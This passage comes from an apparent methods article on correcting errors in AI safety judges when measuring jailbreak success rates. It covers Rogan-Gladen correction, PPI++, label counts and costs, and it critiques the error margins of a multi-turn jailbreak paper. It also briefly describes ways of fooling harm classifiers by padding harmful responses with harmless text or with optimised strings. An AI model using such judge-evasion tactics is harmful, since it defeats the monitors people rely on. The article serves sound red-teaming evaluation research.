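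Dividing by J magnifies such errors. When successes are rare, each percentage point of error in the assumed false positive rate shifts the corrected rate by about 1/J points. That is 1.2 points for the *HarmBench* classifier but about 6 for Qwen2.5-7B, whose J is only 0.16.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that comparisons between models are even less reliable. In one test, two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using error rates pooled across both models, increased the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so the pooled error rates did not fit either model.

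These were exam questions, not jailbreaks, and a J of 0.09 is unusually poor. But Fiedler found a milder version of the problem in mathematics, where the models were almost equally accurate and the judge's error rates looked similar for both. The correction still favoured Qwen by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. It could also misrank two attacks with similar success rates.

### An error margin that is too narrow

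*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in giving enough detail to check how judge errors affect its results. It presents an attack in which a language model plans a multi-turn conversation, records tactics that worked, and returns to an earlier point when an attempt fails. The target models had a safety prompt as extra protection. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, judged each turn.

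To validate the judge, two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 300 samples, of which 279 were usable, and settled disagreements by discussion. The judge correctly flagged 104 of 122 violations and wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless samples. Its false positive rate was 9.6% and its miss rate 14.8%, which Rahman and colleagues round up to 12% and 15%. They conclude that judge errors shift the success rate by at most about 2.5 points.

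The published error rates don't support that margin. With a true rate θ, the bias is

reported rate − true rate = 0.12 − 0.27θ

The judge's error in estimating the attack success rate is zero at a true rate of 44% and stays within 2.5 points only between about 35% and 54%. The judge would overstate success by 9 points at a true rate of 10% and understate it by nearly 10 points at 80%.

The attack's average reported success rate was 70.6%. Rahman and colleagues correct it with the Rogan-Gladen formula and report about 70%, but the formula gives (0.706 − 0.12) ÷ 0.73, which is 80%, or 81% with unrounded error rates. Accounting only for uncertainty from the limited number of labels, the interval around the 81% estimate is about 74% to 87%, which excludes their figure.

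The 80% is not trustworthy either. The students' labels and the judge's verdicts were compared on whether any violation had occurred, but the attack counts as successful only after a severe one. The judge also has up to eight turns, and up to three tries, in which to report success. Rahman and colleagues estimate the chance of a false severe verdict at about 5% and infer that about 95% of reported successes are real. If the 5% applies to each turn and errors are independent, a harmless eight-turn conversation has a 34% chance of at least one false success. They acknowledge that errors are probably correlated and that a wrong verdict can change what the attacker tries next.

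Another of their results shows that the correction doesn't fit this design. An earlier attack, GALA, had a reported success rate of 89.6% on unprotected target models. Correcting that with the same error rates gives 106%. A judge that detects 85% of violations can't produce a rate above 85% from single verdicts, so the repeated verdicts probably raised the reported rate, although the judge's recall may also have been higher on those outputs.

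Rahman and colleagues use the 2.5-point margin to defend a 3.4-point lead over a rival attack, X-Teaming. If the judge made errors at the same rates on both attacks, the measured gap would be smaller than the true one, but the order would not change. But with true rates near 80%, a difference in recall of about four points between the attacks could account for the whole lead. The validation sample could not detect such a difference, because the standard error of recall is already about three points when all attacks are pooled. It is also unclear whether the same judge scored both attacks, since X-Teaming kept its own GPT-4o verifier, with its scores converted to the new scale.

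A smaller inconsistency in the validation is that the paper describes a kappa of 0.73 as agreement between the students in one place and as agreement between the judge and people in another. The judge's kappa calculated from the published counts is 0.76.

### Intervals that include judge error

The usual confidence interval for a success rate reflects only the number of outputs. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which also includes uncertainty about the judge:

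variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] ÷ (r + s − 1)²

Here p is the reported rate on n outputs, θ the corrected rate, r the recall, and s the specificity. The labelled sample contains m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful outputs. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples.

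Suppose the classifier in the worked example judges 1,000 outputs from the new attack. Its reported rate of 20% has an ordinary interval of 17.5% to 22.5%, far above the true 5%. With Gao's 596 labels, the corrected interval runs from 0% to about 10.5%. About 70% of its variance comes from uncertainty about the error rates, so judging more outputs would narrow the interval only slightly.

In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the ordinary ones almost never did. The simulated judge behaved identically on the labelled and unlabelled outputs. With real attacks, the judge may behave differently on the two sets, and the corrected interval doesn't widen when that happens.

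### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores all of the attack's outputs, and people label a random sample of them. For each output in the sample, the researcher calculates the human label minus the judge's verdict, then adds the average of these differences to the judge's overall rate.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets. In the form that Fiedler uses, it is

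estimated rate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose the judge flags 20% of an attack's outputs, and people label a random 200 of them. They find 9 successes (4.5%), while the judge flags 44 of the same 200 (22%). The judge's higher rate in the sample suggests that the sample contains slightly too many outputs that look harmful, so the estimate should be lower than 4.5%. With λ = 1, as in the original method, the estimate is 4.5% + (20% − 22%) = 2.5%.

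PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the *HarmBench* classifier's error rates and a true rate of 5%, λ is about 0.24, which gives 4.0%. If the judge is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels, so PPI++ is much safer than Rogan-Gladen when J is low. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead with both judges, but overstated the lead at about 14 or 15 points.

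Lee and colleagues object that the method fails if the labelled sample contains a different share of successes from the outputs being measured. The worked example confirms this. On Gao's set, the judge's rate was about 7.5 points above the human rate. Subtracting that from the new attack's reported 20% gives about 12%, but the true rate is 5%. Rogan-Gladen doesn't have this problem because, in theory, recall and specificity don't depend on the share of successes.

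The two papers recommend different methods because Lee and colleagues assume the success rate changes while the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas Fiedler is concerned with a judge whose errors depend on the model it grades. Jailbreak studies face both problems, since attacks differ in how often they succeed and in how often they mislead the judge. PPI++ corrects for both when it uses fresh labels from each attack. Fiedler shows that adapting PPI++ to use labels from elsewhere, which don't correct for both, turns it into Rogan-Gladen.

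### How many labels an attack needs

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. Their judge has 90% recall and 70% specificity and reports an attack success rate of 30%, which implies a true rate of zero. Since a rate can't be negative, the lower half of the interval is cut off. If the same judge reported 50%, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

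The next table shows roughly how many labels it takes to estimate one attack's success rate to within five percentage points. It assumes that the judge has the *HarmBench* classifier's error rates on Gao's set, that the labels come from a random sample of the attack's outputs, and that the judge can score an unlimited number of other outputs.

| True success rate | Human labels alone | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
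|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 60 | 300 |
| 20% | 245 | 125 | 260 |
| 50% | 385 | 125 | 185 |

At a true attack success rate of 5%, Rogan-Gladen needs four times as many labels as ignoring the judge. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to measure directly how often the attack succeeded. PPI++ uses them for both but saves only 15 labels, because most of the outputs this classifier flags at such a low success rate are harmless. The judge is much more useful when about half of the attempts succeed.

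Lee and colleagues derive a rule for when Rogan-Gladen beats human labels alone. If recall and specificity are both 90%, it does so only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If both are 95%, the range is 6% to 94%, and if both are below about 85%, the judge never helps. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two model responses, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

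A five-point margin is too wide for many purposes. At a true rate of 5%, it would give an interval from 0% to 10%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, or about 240 with PPI++. Comparing two attacks takes even more labels. With a judge as accurate as the one in *ATTCK-R* and true rates around 70%, a margin of 3.4 points on the difference would require about 680 labels for each attack. Testing both attacks on the same requests can reduce that number if the attacks tend to succeed on the same ones.

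The unit to label depends on the attack. If an attack samples thousands of responses but submits one per request, the researcher should draw requests at random and label the submitted responses. If any response can count as a success, someone has to read every response the judge flagged for the chosen requests, and may still miss successes that the judge did not flag.

### What the labels cost

A study of eight attacks on three target models has 24 success rates to estimate. If each true rate is about 20%, PPI++ requires about 3,000 labels in total for five-point margins. At the $1.84 per response that Souly and colleagues paid, these labels cost about $5,500. Using human labels alone would cost about $10,800, so using the judge saves roughly half. If the true rates are 5%, the costs are about $2,600 with the judge and $3,300 without it, a saving of only about $700.

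Using Rogan-Gladen with one set of 260 labels shared among all 24 combinations would cost less than $500. But this assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same for every combination, which is expensive to test. Measuring its false positive rate on one attack to within five points takes about 200 harmless outputs, more than PPI++ needs to estimate that attack's success rate. Fiedler also warns that researchers can't get all the savings from shared labels, because they need labels from each model to justify the sharing.

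A small study may not need a correction, because people can label every response and the judge's errors then don't affect the result. Testing an attack once on each of 100 requests produces 100 responses, which cost about $184 to label. The success rate would still be uncertain as an estimate for other requests, by about eight percentage points either way if the true rate is 20%.

These prices are for contracted raters who apply a written rule. Each label costs more if the criterion requires a chemist to check whether a recipe works, so a judge that halves the number of labels needed becomes more valuable.

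### What papers should report

Gao, Chouldechova and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and Fiedler make overlapping recommendations. Together they ask for:

- a precise definition of what the success rate measures, including how many attempts count towards each success (Chouldechova and colleagues)
- the raw success rate next to the corrected one, with the name of the correction (Gao and Fiedler)
- the judge's error rates for each target model and each attack (Chouldechova and colleagues), with confidence intervals (Fiedler)
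- the size and origin of the labelled sample, and a justification if several models share it (Fiedler)
- an interval that includes uncertainty about the judge (Lee and colleagues) and a statement of which sources of variation it covers (Fiedler)
- for comparisons, the difference in J between the models compared, and a weaker claim if it is large or if J is low (Fiedler)
- the result of at least one attempt to fool the judge without removing the harmful content (Gao)

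The last item matters because a correction based on ordinary outputs doesn't cover responses that mislead the judge. Gao tested four additions of harmless text to harmful responses. At least one of them reversed a correct verdict in 57% to 100% of cases for the three prompted models, compared with 3.4% for the *HarmBench* classifier. Gao therefore advises researchers to prefer a dedicated classifier, although the comparison included only small prompted models. An optimised string of characters still made the classifier give the wrong verdict in 21 of 30 cases.

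Some of these recommendations take little effort to follow. A table for each attack needs only a few lines to show the four counts of agreement and disagreement between judge and humans, and readers can calculate precision, recall, specificity and J from it. Rahman and colleagues published such a table for their whole validation sample, so readers can check their margin. Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the labelled outputs.
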